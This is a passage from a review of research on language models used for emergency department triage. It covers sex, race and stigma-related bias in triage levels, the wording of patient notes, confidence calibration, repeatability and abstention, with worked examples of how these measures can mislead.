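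DeepSeek would have passed the other two fairness checks. The share of patients it put at levels 1 and 2 differed by 2.4 percentage points between the sexes, and at any given level, admission rates for men and women differed by at most 1.3 points. The gaps were small because DeepSeek's flips left a net difference of about four pairs in 100, too few to move a whole group's averages much. A hospital that checked only group averages could easily miss an imbalance concentrated in one complaint.

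### Flips that occur without any change

A model may assign different triage levels to the same text, even at settings meant to make its answers repeatable. Researchers therefore need to measure how often the level changes when they repeat the same prompt. If 10% of levels change on repetition, a 12% change rate after switching the patient's sex is only weak evidence that sex affects the model's answers.

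Young and Matthews ran this check only on Gemini-3-Flash. They sent it 500 records twice and got 499 usable pairs of answers. The triage level changed in two of those pairs (0.4%). For the other models, they relied on a 5% threshold they had set in advance, and concluded that all five were sensitive to the patient's sex.

The researchers' own results cast doubt on that conclusion. Once they had removed the name, age and sex and made the pronouns neutral, the two versions of each record should have been identical, so any remaining flips must have come mainly from asking the model twice. Nemotron still changed its answer in 63.5% of pairs. Its flip rate of 43.8% with the plain prompt therefore shows that it is too erratic for triage, and is no evidence that it is sensitive to sex. DeepSeek and Mistral also flipped about as often with these details hidden as with them visible. But nearly all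 of Gemini's flips disappeared when the details were hidden, so the name and sex probably caused them.

The direction of the flips is better evidence than their number, since random flips should affect men and women equally. DeepSeek's ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00 when the details were hidden, so it seems to rate women as less urgent, even though most of its individual flips may be random.

The same problem affects an attempt to separate the effects of name and stated sex. Changing only the sex flipped 19.2% of Gemini's triage levels, and changing only the name, to another of the same sex and race, flipped 18.5%. Changing both flipped only 11.7%. Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name makes the model's answer more stable. A simpler possible explanation is that the single-change versions ran on a different hosting service from the main test. DeepSeek's results are easier to interpret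 because it ran on one service throughout. Changing only the name had no clear directional effect (a ratio of 1.02), while changing only the stated sex worked against women (1.57).

### Hiding the patient's details

Gemini's flip rate was 0.5% with names, ages and sex removed from the input. Removing these details makes both versions of the record the same, so any model that answers consistently will score close to zero on this test. The result can't show whether the model still treats women differently because of clues in their medicines, history or choice of words.

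Guerra-Adames and colleagues ran a more informative test on the Boston records. They retrained their imitator on notes without any mention of sex, then compared the triage levels it assigned to real men and women. The difference in average level fell from 0.033 to almost zero, and agreement with the nurses rose slightly, from a weighted kappa of 0.603 to 0.627. In that dataset, the model did not seem to reproduce the difference from other clues in the notes. The researchers did not repeat this test in Bordeaux.

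Hiding patient details can also remove information needed for triage. Age affects how dangerous many complaints are, and sex can matter too, since a woman with abdominal pain may have an ectopic pregnancy. When Young and Matthews hid age, name and sex, Gemini's kappa with the nurses' triage levels barely changed, but DeepSeek's fell from 0.535 to 0.446 and Nemotron's from 0.436 to 0.208.

Young and Matthews conclude that DeepSeek's bias was partly due to age, because a ratio of 1.25 remained when they hid name and sex but kept age. That conclusion is doubtful because, in this experiment, they compared each partly hidden record with the original, which still showed name and sex. The 1.25 may therefore reflect the effect of hiding those details rather than any remaining bias.

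Telling a model to ignore demographics was less reliable than hiding them. The instruction reduced Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 without lowering its accuracy, but DeepSeek's stayed at 2.12. Mistral's flip rate roughly tripled, and GPT-4.1-Nano's roughly quadrupled.

### Race and other characteristics

A team at Mount Sinai in New York published the largest test of how patient characteristics affect models' recommendations in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. The researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, repeating each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* The summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+.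 They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

Triage priority seems to have been the least affected of these decisions. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) reported an earlier version of the research in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, with 500 invented cases and 23 patient identities. Nine models classified each case as urgent or non-urgent. Across all nine, the likelihood of an "urgent" rating was only 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points higher for Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients than for a patient with no stated identity. Only two models showed significant differences on their own. The effect on recommendations for mental health assessment was much larger. GPT-4o, for example, was 73% more likely to recommend an assessment for a homeless patient.

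In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) started with 205 Boston patients, dropped those with mostly missing data, and wrote 12 versions of each remaining record, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 assigned ESI levels. Five showed statistically significant differences by race, and three of those also gave women more urgent levels than men. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant differences.

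The biggest reported gap came from GPT-4o-mini, which gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and White men 3.05. The 2,280 records imply 190 patients, but the model's published averages do not fit that number. They all fit a sample of 65, so the gap may apply to only some of the patients.

Lee and colleagues also write that every model gave White men the lowest priority. Their table of averages shows this for only three of the seven models, including one in which White men tied with Asian men. In the other four, American Indian, Black or Native Hawaiian men had the least urgent average, although the differences were not significant for two of these models.

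### Where the studies disagree

The studies differ on which patients are at a disadvantage. The Bordeaux imitator, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-3-Flash gave women less urgent triage levels, while GPT-4o-mini and two Claude 3 models gave them more urgent ones. The models in the Mount Sinai research mostly gave Black patients slightly higher priority, whereas the nurses Joseph and colleagues studied gave them lower priority. Lee and colleagues suspect that safety training, which aims to stop models from discriminating, may have overcorrected, but they did not test this explanation.

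Some of the disagreement about the size of the difference comes from the choice of measure. Young and Matthews describe their ratios as substantially larger than the Bordeaux result, but they compare a ratio with a percentage. The Bordeaux figures of 4.9% and 3.6% give a ratio of about 1.36 when the patient's sex is changed from male to female, almost the same as Gemini's 1.34. The net difference was about one pair in 100 in Bordeaux, two for Gemini and four for DeepSeek.

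The choice of measure may also help explain why findings on step-by-step prompts conflict. Young and Matthews found that such a prompt raised flip rates in four of their five models, while Lee and colleagues found that it reduced differences between groups. GPT-4o-mini's gap between White men and Native Hawaiian women, for example, fell from 0.66 to 0.23. Longer answers give a model more chances to reach a different result, and random changes add to the flip rate but tend to cancel out in a group average. This can't be the full explanation, though, because DeepSeek's net difference against women also grew, from about four pairs in 100 to about nine.

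Both studies found that step-by-step prompts can make triage less accurate. In Young and Matthews's test, kappa fell for all five models. Gemini's fell from 0.598 to 0.006 because it assigned level 1 in 93% of its answers, compared with 1.6% under the plain prompt. Young and Matthews think that listing risk factors makes models treat each one as a reason for greater urgency. Gemini's drop could also have come from software picking the wrong number out of long answers. In Lee and colleagues' separate accuracy test on Boston records, a step-by-step prompt that included ESI guidelines lowered kappa from 0.562 to 0.386.

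None of these counterfactual tests reproduces the language barrier that Joseph and colleagues describe. When a patient and nurse cannot understand each other well, the record can leave out the symptom that should have changed the triage level. Adding "speaks Spanish" to a complete record would show only whether a model reacts to the label. To study the effect of such omissions, researchers would need records of real triage interviews, with and without interpreters.

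## The effect of stigmatising and social details in the record

A patient's race should not change the triage level, and sex should change it only for certain complaints, so it is a warning sign if a model's answer changes when either is altered. Frequent visits, a psychiatric history, homelessness and drug use are harder to judge. They can prejudice a reader against the patient, but they can also indicate how ill the patient is, so a model that changes its answer because of one of them is not necessarily wrong.

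### Clinical context or stigma

In a hypothetical case, a 45-year-old man arrives with a fever and back pain, and his record mentions that he injects heroin. Injecting can carry bacteria into the blood and from there to the spine, so a nurse has good reason to move him from level 3 to level 2. The detail is useful clinical context, but the stigma attached to it might lead another nurse to suspect that he has come for painkillers, put him at level 4 and miss a dangerous illness.

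A psychiatric history can also have either effect. *Psychiatric Emergency or General Emergency* cites research showing that 34% to 50% of psychiatric patients in emergency departments also had a physical illness, and that people with mental health diagnoses had 1.4 to 2 times the usual risk of cardiovascular disease. If anything, a psychiatric history is a reason to take chest pain more seriously, but clinicians sometimes do the opposite. For *Diagnostic Overshadowing and Other Challenges Involved in the Diagnostic Process*, Shefer, Henderson and colleagues (2014) interviewed 39 doctors and nurses at four UK hospitals, who described missed diagnoses and delays after staff attributed patients' physical symptoms to mental illness. Interviews can't show how often this happens. ESI may not help much, since *Care of Psychiatric Patients* calls it weak for triaging this group, though that paper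 predates the current version of the scale.

A flip rate alone is a poor measure of the effect of stigmatising and social details. The direction of a change and the patient's later outcome are more informative.

### Pairs of patients with a known outcome

UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which Philip Jarrett and colleagues used patient outcomes to identify harmful changes in models' choices. Using emergency records from Stanford and the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC-IV-ED, the researchers paired patients who had looked about equally ill on arrival. Only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. Three open models chose which patient should go first. Given neutral clinical information, all three picked the patient who later deteriorated at a rate well above chance. The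 researchers then added a detail to that patient's summary and asked the models to choose again.

Suppose two women arrive with abdominal pain. The first later goes to intensive care and the second goes home. The model correctly puts the first woman ahead, but it reverses the order when the first woman's summary also mentions 17 visits in the past year. Because the outcomes are known, the researchers can call this change harmful without deciding what the first woman's triage level should have been.

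*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a study of 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail. Mentioning frequent visits did some harm in every model and dataset, and moved the choice away from the patient who deteriorated in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. These are the worst results for each detail, so the usual effect was smaller and varied a lot between models.

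A patient's deterioration can show that the model ranked that patient too low without showing that it was wrong to use a detail such as frequent visits. Suppose that among patients with similar abdominal pain, 2 in 100 frequent visitors deteriorate and 4 in 100 of the others do. If a model compares one patient from each group and only one of them deteriorates, it will be the frequent visitor about a third of the time, so a model that puts the other patient first will usually be right. But if researchers add the label only to patients who did deteriorate, every choice that changes because of it will count as harm. To test whether frequent visits are a useful clue, researchers would have to give the models each patient's true history and see whether the choices improved.

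The study shows that one line about a patient's background can outweigh the clinical findings that had led a model to choose the right patient. A nurse who relied on such a model would see only the final ranking and could not tell that the line had changed it.

### How the record is worded

Jarrett and colleagues also compared neutral and stigmatising wording. The stigmatising version did more harm in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, but the published examples differ in their facts as well as their tone, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tone. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Someone who took heroin today may be at risk of slowed breathing, which is a reason for more urgency. A model that lowers the patient's priority after reading the second version is making a worse mistake than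 overreacting to rude language.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, came closer to isolating the effect of stigmatising language, though they tested treatment decisions rather than triage. They wrote a neutral note for each of four patients, who had sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, and then replaced up to 21 phrases with stigmatising ones. Some of these cast doubt on the patient. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" was changed to say that he was "insisting" his pain was still a 10. Others blamed the patient for missing treatment or used demeaning descriptions. Vital signs and test results stayed the same.

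Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each chose one of four treatment plans, which the researchers scored at 0, 50 or 100 points. For the man with sickle cell pain, a non-opioid painkiller scored 0, a moderate dose of either of two opioids scored 50, and a high dose scored 100. All nine models tended to choose less intensive treatment when the notes were stigmatising. A single stigmatising sentence produced a significant change, and more sentences produced a larger one. Expressions of doubt had the greatest effect on treatment. Scores fell most for the patient with fibromyalgia, which no blood test or scan can confirm.

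The scoring counts more care as better care, which is not always true. The top score for knee pain required both an MRI and a referral to a surgeon. Some phrases also changed the facts slightly. In the neutral note, the patient "sometimes" needed more oxycodone than prescribed, while in the stigmatising one he "frequently" overused it. But these flaws are unlikely to explain a shift in the same direction across nine models and four conditions.

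The wording of the notes had a much larger effect than the patient's name, age, gender or race. Huang and colleagues conclude that the main source of unfair treatment by models is shifting from open prejudice to how notes are framed. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a note could contain up to 21 stigmatising phrases but only one patient identity.

The researchers tested two remedies, both only on the most affected model for each condition. The first was to turn up the model's reasoning, which had been off or at its lowest setting in the main test. This shrank the effect of the wording but did not remove it. The second, having the model rewrite the note in neutral language before deciding, helped less.

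A separate program trained for the purpose may be better at finding such language. In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, researchers trained the small model Llama-3 8B on labelled intensive-care notes. It identified stigmatising notes with 97.2% accuracy and did equally well on notes from another hospital system. However, finding a phrase is easier than rewriting it without losing a fact, and triage notes are shorter than intensive-care notes.

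Neutral writing by the triage nurse can't fully protect a patient from stigmatising language in older notes. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out that staff can copy a term such as "non-compliant" or "poor historian" from one visit's notes to the next. A triage tool that looks up past notes could therefore retrieve a judgement that someone made years earlier about a different illness.

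### Open models told to ignore the details

A hospital could instruct a model to disregard such details. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 352 cases from a US children's hospital. The researchers prompted ten open models to base the ESI level on the child's clinical condition, and listed details that should not affect it, including past visits, psychiatric history, substance use and housing. They ran each case without any of these details, then added one at a time and counted how often the level changed.

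They first repeated the same prompts five times, a check Young and Matthews made for only one of their models. One small medical model gave the same answer all five times in fewer than 4% of cases, so the researchers dropped it. The other nine gave almost perfectly repeatable answers.

Despite the instruction, Qwen2.5-7B changed its triage level in 16.0% of tests. The version the same group had trained on local nurses' decisions did so in 5.3%. Larger models and those with medical training were not consistently more stable. GPT-OSS-120B changed its level in 40.8% of tests, and one of the larger MedGemma models, which Google adapted for medicine, did so in 41.2%. A text-only MedGemma of the same size seems to have been even worse. In the paper's breakdown, it changed its level in more than 70% of cases after a demographic or socioeconomic detail, usually by more than one level, although no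 model exceeds 41.2% in the paper's overall figures. MedLLaMA2-7B, a small medical model, changed its level in only about 11% of cases after a demographic detail.

A model that put every child at level 3 would never change its answer, so stability alone doesn't show that a model triages well. To test for this, Aljohani and colleagues added findings that should make a case more urgent. When the added line described a child having a seizure, the trained Qwen model chose a more urgent level in every case, compared with 86% for the untrained version. For severe pain, the figures were 90% and 64%. The researchers report this check only for the two Qwen models, so MedLLaMA2's answers may be stable because it responds too little to any added detail, including urgent findings.

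The table shows the percentage of cases in which Qwen2.5-7B moved to a less or more urgent level after each added detail.

| Added detail | Untrained, less urgent | Untrained, more urgent | Trained, less urgent | Trained, more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several recent visits | 19.3 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| No visits in six months | 19.6 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| Psychiatric diagnosis and past admission | 1.7 | 14.2 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
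| No psychiatric history | 10.2 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Active substance use disorder | 19.9 | 6.5 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| No substance use | 10.8 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Homeless or unstable housing | 2.6 | 15.6 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Stable housing | 18.2 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Arrived on a weekday in the daytime | 16.5 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 0.9 |

The untrained model lowered the urgency just as often for children with no recent visits as for frequent visitors, and nearly as often for those who arrived on a weekday in the daytime. Much of the 16.0% in the first row may therefore be a reaction to any extra line of reassuring or irrelevant text, rather than to frequent visits in particular. Comparing each detail with its opposite gives a better idea of the detail's own effect. By that comparison, homelessness and a psychiatric history made the untrained model more cautious, frequent visits made little difference, and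 substance use lowered the urgency somewhat.

The result for psychiatric history is the opposite of what Jarrett and colleagues found, but the patients and the tasks both differed. A model assigning an ESI level may treat a past psychiatric admission as a sign that the child could be at risk of self-harm, which can justify level 2. A model predicting which of two patients will deteriorate may instead attribute the physical symptoms to mental illness.

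Training did not remove every unwanted effect. A child's triage level should not depend on how busy the department is, but when the added line described a busy night or weekend, the trained model lowered the urgency in 10.5% of cases, up from 7.1% before training.

Aljohani and colleagues accept that some of the added details can be clinically relevant, including a recent hospital stay, an ambulance crew's advance warning and concerns about safety at home. However, their prompt told the model to ignore past hospital stays and domestic safety. The untrained model raised the urgency in 33% of cases after a line about safety at home was added. This broke the prompt's instructions, but a paediatric nurse might well consider it the right decision.

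The researchers also repeated the test on 245 handbook-style cases, where the trained model kept its original level about 96% of the time. They describe these cases as external, but the model's training data also included 245 handbook-style cases. If these are the same cases, the test was not independent.

### Details that stand in for race

A detail in the record can disadvantage a group of patients without mentioning that group. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, on 220 Boston records with one added sentence about the patient's circumstances. The sentences covered 32 topics, such as insurance, employment or past visits, each with a favourable and an unfavourable version. For three-quarters of the topics, the average triage level differed significantly between the two versions. For some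 topics, both versions moved the level in the same direction, which Zhang takes as evidence that the model reacts to certain words without understanding them. The model might also have reacted to the presence of an extra sentence, whatever it said, as Qwen2.5-7B seems to have done.

Zhang tried to remove clinical information from his sentences, but some still contained details that a nurse could reasonably respond to. In the favourable sentence about living near the hospital, the patient arrived within 10 minutes of the first symptoms, which matters a great deal if the problem is a stroke. In the unfavourable one about insurance, the patient delayed care because of cost.

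A clinically useful detail, such as arrival by ambulance, can still lead to unequal treatment. GPT-4o-mini treated ambulance arrival as a sign of greater urgency, which is often sensible. But in the Boston data, White patients were more likely than Black patients at the same triage level to come by ambulance. A model that gives extra weight to ambulance arrival will therefore tend to favour White patients, even if race is removed from the record. Removing the mode of arrival instead would discard useful clinical information.

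### How the findings on race fit together

Jarrett and colleagues found no consistent harm from adding race, language or insurance status. Their finding is compatible with studies in which a model's triage levels did change with race, partly because of how Jarrett and colleagues defined harm. If the word "Black" makes a model rate a patient as more urgent, adding it to the summary of the patient who later deteriorates makes the model more likely to choose that patient, so the label appears harmless or even helpful.

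Several models rate cases as more urgent when a social detail is added. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an experiment in which teams of open models triaged Boston cases with and without a racial label. Adding "Black" made the decisions more urgent in 57 of 60 runs and less urgent in none. In Aljohani and colleagues' test, the untrained Qwen model raised the urgency in 17% of cases when an added line said the child needed an interpreter, compared with 5% when the line gave the language as English.

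The tasks also differ. A small change in how urgent a patient seems can move a borderline case from level 3 to level 2 without changing which of two patients a model would rank first. The models differ too. Other tests of racial labels found significant differences in some models but not others, so three open models could easily show no consistent pattern.

A label that raises one patient's priority can still harm others in the queue. Adding the label to the record of the patient who stayed well would reveal this, because a model that favoured the label would start choosing the wrong patient.

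## Overconfidence and inconsistent answers

If a model assigns the wrong triage level to three patients in ten, a nurse needs to know which answers to doubt. Some systems attach a confidence score to each answer for this purpose. The score is useful only if high-confidence answers are right more often than low-confidence ones.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving fuller bands more weight:

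ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

N is the total number of answers and n_b is the number in band b. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. In this invented example, a model has made 100 triage decisions:

| Average confidence | Decisions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 25 points | 0.125 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points | 0.030 |
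| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.155, and most of it comes from the highest confidence band, where a nurse would be least inclined to check the model's answer. A well-calibrated model would make two or three errors in 50 decisions at 95% confidence, but this model made 15.

A low ECE does not prove that the confidence figure is useful. This model was right 68 times in 100. If it had reported 68% confidence for every patient, its ECE would have been 0, but the figure would not have helped the nurse tell which 32 triage levels were wrong.

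### Where a confidence figure comes from

A confidence figure can come from three places, and they may disagree about the same patient.

- *Stated confidence.* The prompt asks for a number and the model writes, say, "85". This is generated text like the rest of the answer.
- *Probabilities of the levels.* Software reads off the probability the model gives each level, perhaps 70% for level 3, 25% for level 2 and 5% for level 4. Not every commercial model makes these available.
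- *Agreement across repeated runs.* Software sends the same case ten times. If nine answers are level 3, the confidence is 90%.

Some companies now sell decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of options and write no text. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one of these, Jev, with four general-purpose models that had to state their probabilities. The 135 decision points came from 62 reconstructed cases of patients seeking advice, not from hospital triage. At each point, the model could ask a question or recommend self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care. The researchers turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum.

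They also reported the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcome and so penalises confident errors heavily. Lower scores are better, and assigning equal probability to all four actions gives a score of 0.75.

| Model | Correct | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0% | 0.241 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 57.0% | 0.133 | 0.630 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.6% | 0.203 | 0.667 |
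| Jev 1.13 | 53.3% | 0.226 | 0.610 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.9% | 0.317 | 0.793 |
| Same probabilities for every patient | 35.6% | 0.009 | 0.730 |

The last row shows a baseline that ignored the patient and always gave the probabilities seen in an earlier set of cases. It had by far the best ECE but would be useless for triage.

Jev's developer trained it to give calibrated probabilities, and it had the best Brier score. But its ECE was worse than that of DeepSeek Flash, which generated its probabilities as text. These ECE figures are rough because only 135 decisions were spread over ten bands. On a second task, judging whether 453 health conversations called for emergency care, Jev's ECE was only 0.081. Good calibration on one task evidently doesn't guarantee good calibration on another, so a hospital would have to measure calibration on its own patients.

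### Sixteen models and 16,107 walk-in patients

The largest study of calibration in hospital triage comes from a German university emergency department. In *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) used the records of all 16,107 adults who walked in between October 2023 and February 2024. The models received the presenting complaint, vital signs and other notes from triage. The reference standard was the nurse's ESI level.

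The models' agreement with the nurse, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Agreement was worse on whether a patient belonged in the emergency department or an urgent care practice, where no model's kappa exceeded 0.30. The models were systematically overconfident, with expected calibration errors of 0.099 to 0.355 based on their stated confidence. An error of 0.355 could mean that a model states 90% confidence on average but matches the nurse about 55% of the time.

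Some of that overconfidence may come from errors in the nurses' labels. If nurses put 20% of patients at the wrong level, a model that was always right and always 100% confident would still have an ECE of 0.20. Labeling errors could not easily account for an ECE of 0.355, but they make the lower figures hard to interpret.

The prompt can also affect the confidence a model reports. *Prompt for a) individual models and b) ensemble setting* is an unsigned document that matches the study's design and appears to be its supplement. It defines confidence as certainty "given data completeness and ambiguity", which differs slightly from the probability of being right, and tells the model to lower it when values are missing. It also includes three example answers with confidences of 70, 30 and 70, which a model might imitate. If the study used this prompt, the models were overconfident even though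 the examples were fairly cautious.

Only one set-up, a stepwise method, reached substantial agreement with the nurses (kappa 0.747). According to the same document, it ran on GPT-5.1 with high reasoning. The software asked the model the ESI questions one at a time, with the rules for each, and ordinary code turned the answers into an ESI level. This may explain why the method did well even though step-by-step prompts mostly lowered accuracy in other studies. Those prompts asked the model to work through the steps in a single reply, whereas here the code controlled the order and the model could not skip a step.

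Benning and colleagues conclude that this kind of structure seems to matter more than a model's size or design. The comparison supports this only if GPT-5.1 did clearly worse with the ordinary prompt at the same reasoning setting.

The decision tree in the supplement also departs from ESI. Anyone who needs two or more resources is assigned level 3 regardless of vital signs, and a patient who needs one resource and has normal vital signs is assigned level 5, whereas ESI would assign level 4. The coughing man with an oxygen saturation of 90% would reach level 2 only if the model had already classified him as high-risk at the second question. A model can evidently reach a kappa close to the nurses' own even with a faulty rule for patients like him.

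### Repeated runs and reworded questions

Benning and colleagues tested reproducibility and found "substantial variability" in 23% of cases. Their abstract does not define "substantial" or give the number of repeats, so the figure is hard to compare with results from other repeat tests. The variability is still worrying, because a patient's place in the queue could depend on which run the nurse saw.

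Language models can give different answers to the same case because they usually pick each word partly at random, favouring the more probable ones. Anyone running an open model can turn this sampling off. Aljohani and colleagues did so in their repeat runs on children's cases, which helps explain why nearly all their models were consistent. The exception was MedGemma-4B-PT, whose answers for the same child differed by an average of 1.5 triage levels between runs. MedGemma-4B-IT, a version further trained to follow instructions, was fully consistent in 97.8% of cases.

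A model may give the same answer when a prompt is repeated but change it when the prompt is altered slightly. You et al. asked Jev whether the information about each patient was enough to recommend care. Sending an identical request changed 2 of 135 answers, reversing the order of the options changed 5, and rewording the question changed 17. The pattern was more extreme with GPT-OSS-120B. For each child, it gave the same triage level all five times, but it often changed the level when Aljohani et al. added a line of background. Software that measured confidence by repeating the prompt would have reported 100% for every child.

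### When models agree with one another

A hospital could instead ask several models and trust the answer when they agree. This works if the models' errors are unrelated, because two models would then seldom make the same mistake on the same patient. But models are trained on similar text and may make the same mistakes when a record has gaps. When Srirag and colleagues tested models on conversations, the models agreed with one another far more than with the correct triage levels.

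In the data from You et al., GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the same action at 110 of the 135 decision points. Luna was right at only 75 of the 135, so at least 35 of the 110 shared answers were wrong. Someone who trusted the two models whenever they agreed would have been misled in at least about 32% of those cases.

Much of the problem was that the models all tended not to ask for more information. At 37 points, the right action was to ask a question first. Sol did so at 10 of them, Luna at 4, Jev and DeepSeek at 3 each, and Gemini at none. Adding a third or fourth model from this group would have done little to prevent that error.

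### Letting the tool stay silent

Abstention means that a tool gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) describes the tradeoff as fewer answers in return for a lower risk of error. In triage, the nurse would see advice for some patients and triage the rest without it.

Showing only high-confidence answers does little to reduce errors if the model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. Suppose a hospital used the model from the first table and showed nurses only answers with at least 90% confidence. Nurses would get advice on 50 patients, and 15 of those answers would be wrong. Withholding advice for the other half of the patients would lower the error rate among the answers shown only from 32% to 30%.

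A test outside medicine shows how much more useful a model can be when its confidence is informative. Jothi (2026), in *Beveridge*, compared his own decision model with five general-purpose language models on business documents. Accuracy was similar, at 93.0% for his model and 91.1% for the best of the others. But his model could automate over 76% of decisions while staying 95% accurate, and none of the general-purpose models could automate any at that standard.

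Decision models can also separate reliable answers from less reliable ones on medical exam questions. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), Jev gave at least 90% probability to its answer on 877 of 1,273 questions, and only 1.7% of those answers were wrong. Another decision model, Solar Decide, was wrong on 10.8% of its answers above the same threshold, so a 90% threshold is not equally reliable across models. Exam questions are also written to have one right answer, while a borderline patient may have no single right triage level.

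Another approach is to let the model decline to answer. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) compared 23 models on medical tasks that included triage, and found that even the most accurate were poor at abstaining when no correct option was available. In psychiatry, *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) found that most models gave a diagnosis in over 60% of the cases that experts considered too incomplete to diagnose, although the models were allowed to abstain. Mistral-3.1-24B abstained more readily, but it also abstained in nearly 60% of the cases that contained enough information.

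You et al. found the same trade-off. When they asked Jev separately whether it had enough information, it flagged 36 of the 37 points that needed a question, up from 3, but also 54 of the 98 that didn't. They then used other cases to set a threshold that would flag at most 10% of patients who needed no question, but the rate on the test cases was 15% to 16%.

### What a threshold should depend on

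A single confidence figure doesn't show which way the answer might be wrong. If a model assigns an 80% probability to level 3, the other 20% could be on level 4, in which case the patient would get a bed slightly early, or on level 2, in which case an emergency could be missed.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, argue that the threshold should reflect the cost of each error. If missing an emergency is C times as bad as a false alarm, the expected cost of treating the patient as non-urgent is p × C, where p is the probability of an emergency. The expected cost of treating the patient as an emergency is 1 − p. The second cost is lower when

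p > 1 / (1 + C)

With C at 5, the threshold is about 17%, so a 20% chance that the patient belongs at level 2 is enough to move him up. With C at 1, the threshold is 50%. Setting C is a decision about priorities that belongs to the hospital, and a model given no value for C will apply its own unstated trade-off.

Yamin and colleagues tested this on the written cases that Ramaswamy and colleagues had used to test ChatGPT Health, the advice tool for the public. That tool had caught only 48% of the clear emergencies and raised false alarms in about 10% of the other cases. Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the tool, for probabilities, and it ranked emergencies above other cases well. When told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, the model caught about 50% more emergencies, with no increase in false alarms.

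This suggests that some undertriage comes from how a model acts on its estimates, which a prompt can change. However, only 64 of the 576 case versions were clear emergencies, and ChatGPT Health's exact configuration is not public. Some models also only partly followed the stated costs. Claude Fable 5, for example, moved in the right direction but by less than the instruction required.

### Early decisions in symptom-assessment apps

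The most direct test of abstention in triage concerns apps that ask people about their symptoms and advise them where to go. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) reports on 16 decision models, 233 synthetic cases and 10,000 real ones. The best models triaged 72.1% of the synthetic cases correctly. They matched an existing triage algorithm on only 56.1% of the real cases, a figure that doesn't show whether the algorithm's advice was right.

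The models were better at recognising emergencies early. The best one used a user's demographics, presenting complaint, risk factors and answers about warning signs. It reached an area under the curve of 0.87, meaning it would score a randomly chosen emergency higher than a randomly chosen non-emergency about 87% of the time. At a 5% error margin, it could classify about half of users as emergencies or non-emergencies, and the rest would continue with the full questionnaire. Bontrup concludes that such models could shorten assessments but should not replace the triage algorithm.

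A 5% error margin could hide serious harm if it counts missed emergencies and false alarms together. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users have an emergency, and the model decides for 500 users and makes 25 errors, or 5%. If all 25 errors were missed emergencies, the model would have missed half of the 50 emergencies. A safe margin for an emergency department would need a separate limit on missed emergencies.

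Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of AI tools that predicted critical illness in adult emergency patients and found an average area under the curve of 0.874. They caution that such a score does not establish that a tool beats conventional triage at the thresholds where staff would act, and that many studies report calibration poorly.

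Abstaining also causes fewer problems in an app than in a hospital. The app can ask the next question, but a triage nurse still has to assign a level within a few minutes. A tool that answered only for the obvious cases would not help the nurse with the borderline ones.

### Clinicians' own confidence

Nurses can be overconfident too. Most of the Swiss nurses whom Jordi and colleagues tested said they were confident in their ratings, though about 40% of their answers were wrong. But each nurse gave only an overall opinion of her ratings after the test, and a nurse who is right about 60% of patients may know quite well which of her decisions were doubtful. These figures therefore can't be compared with the models' calibration errors.

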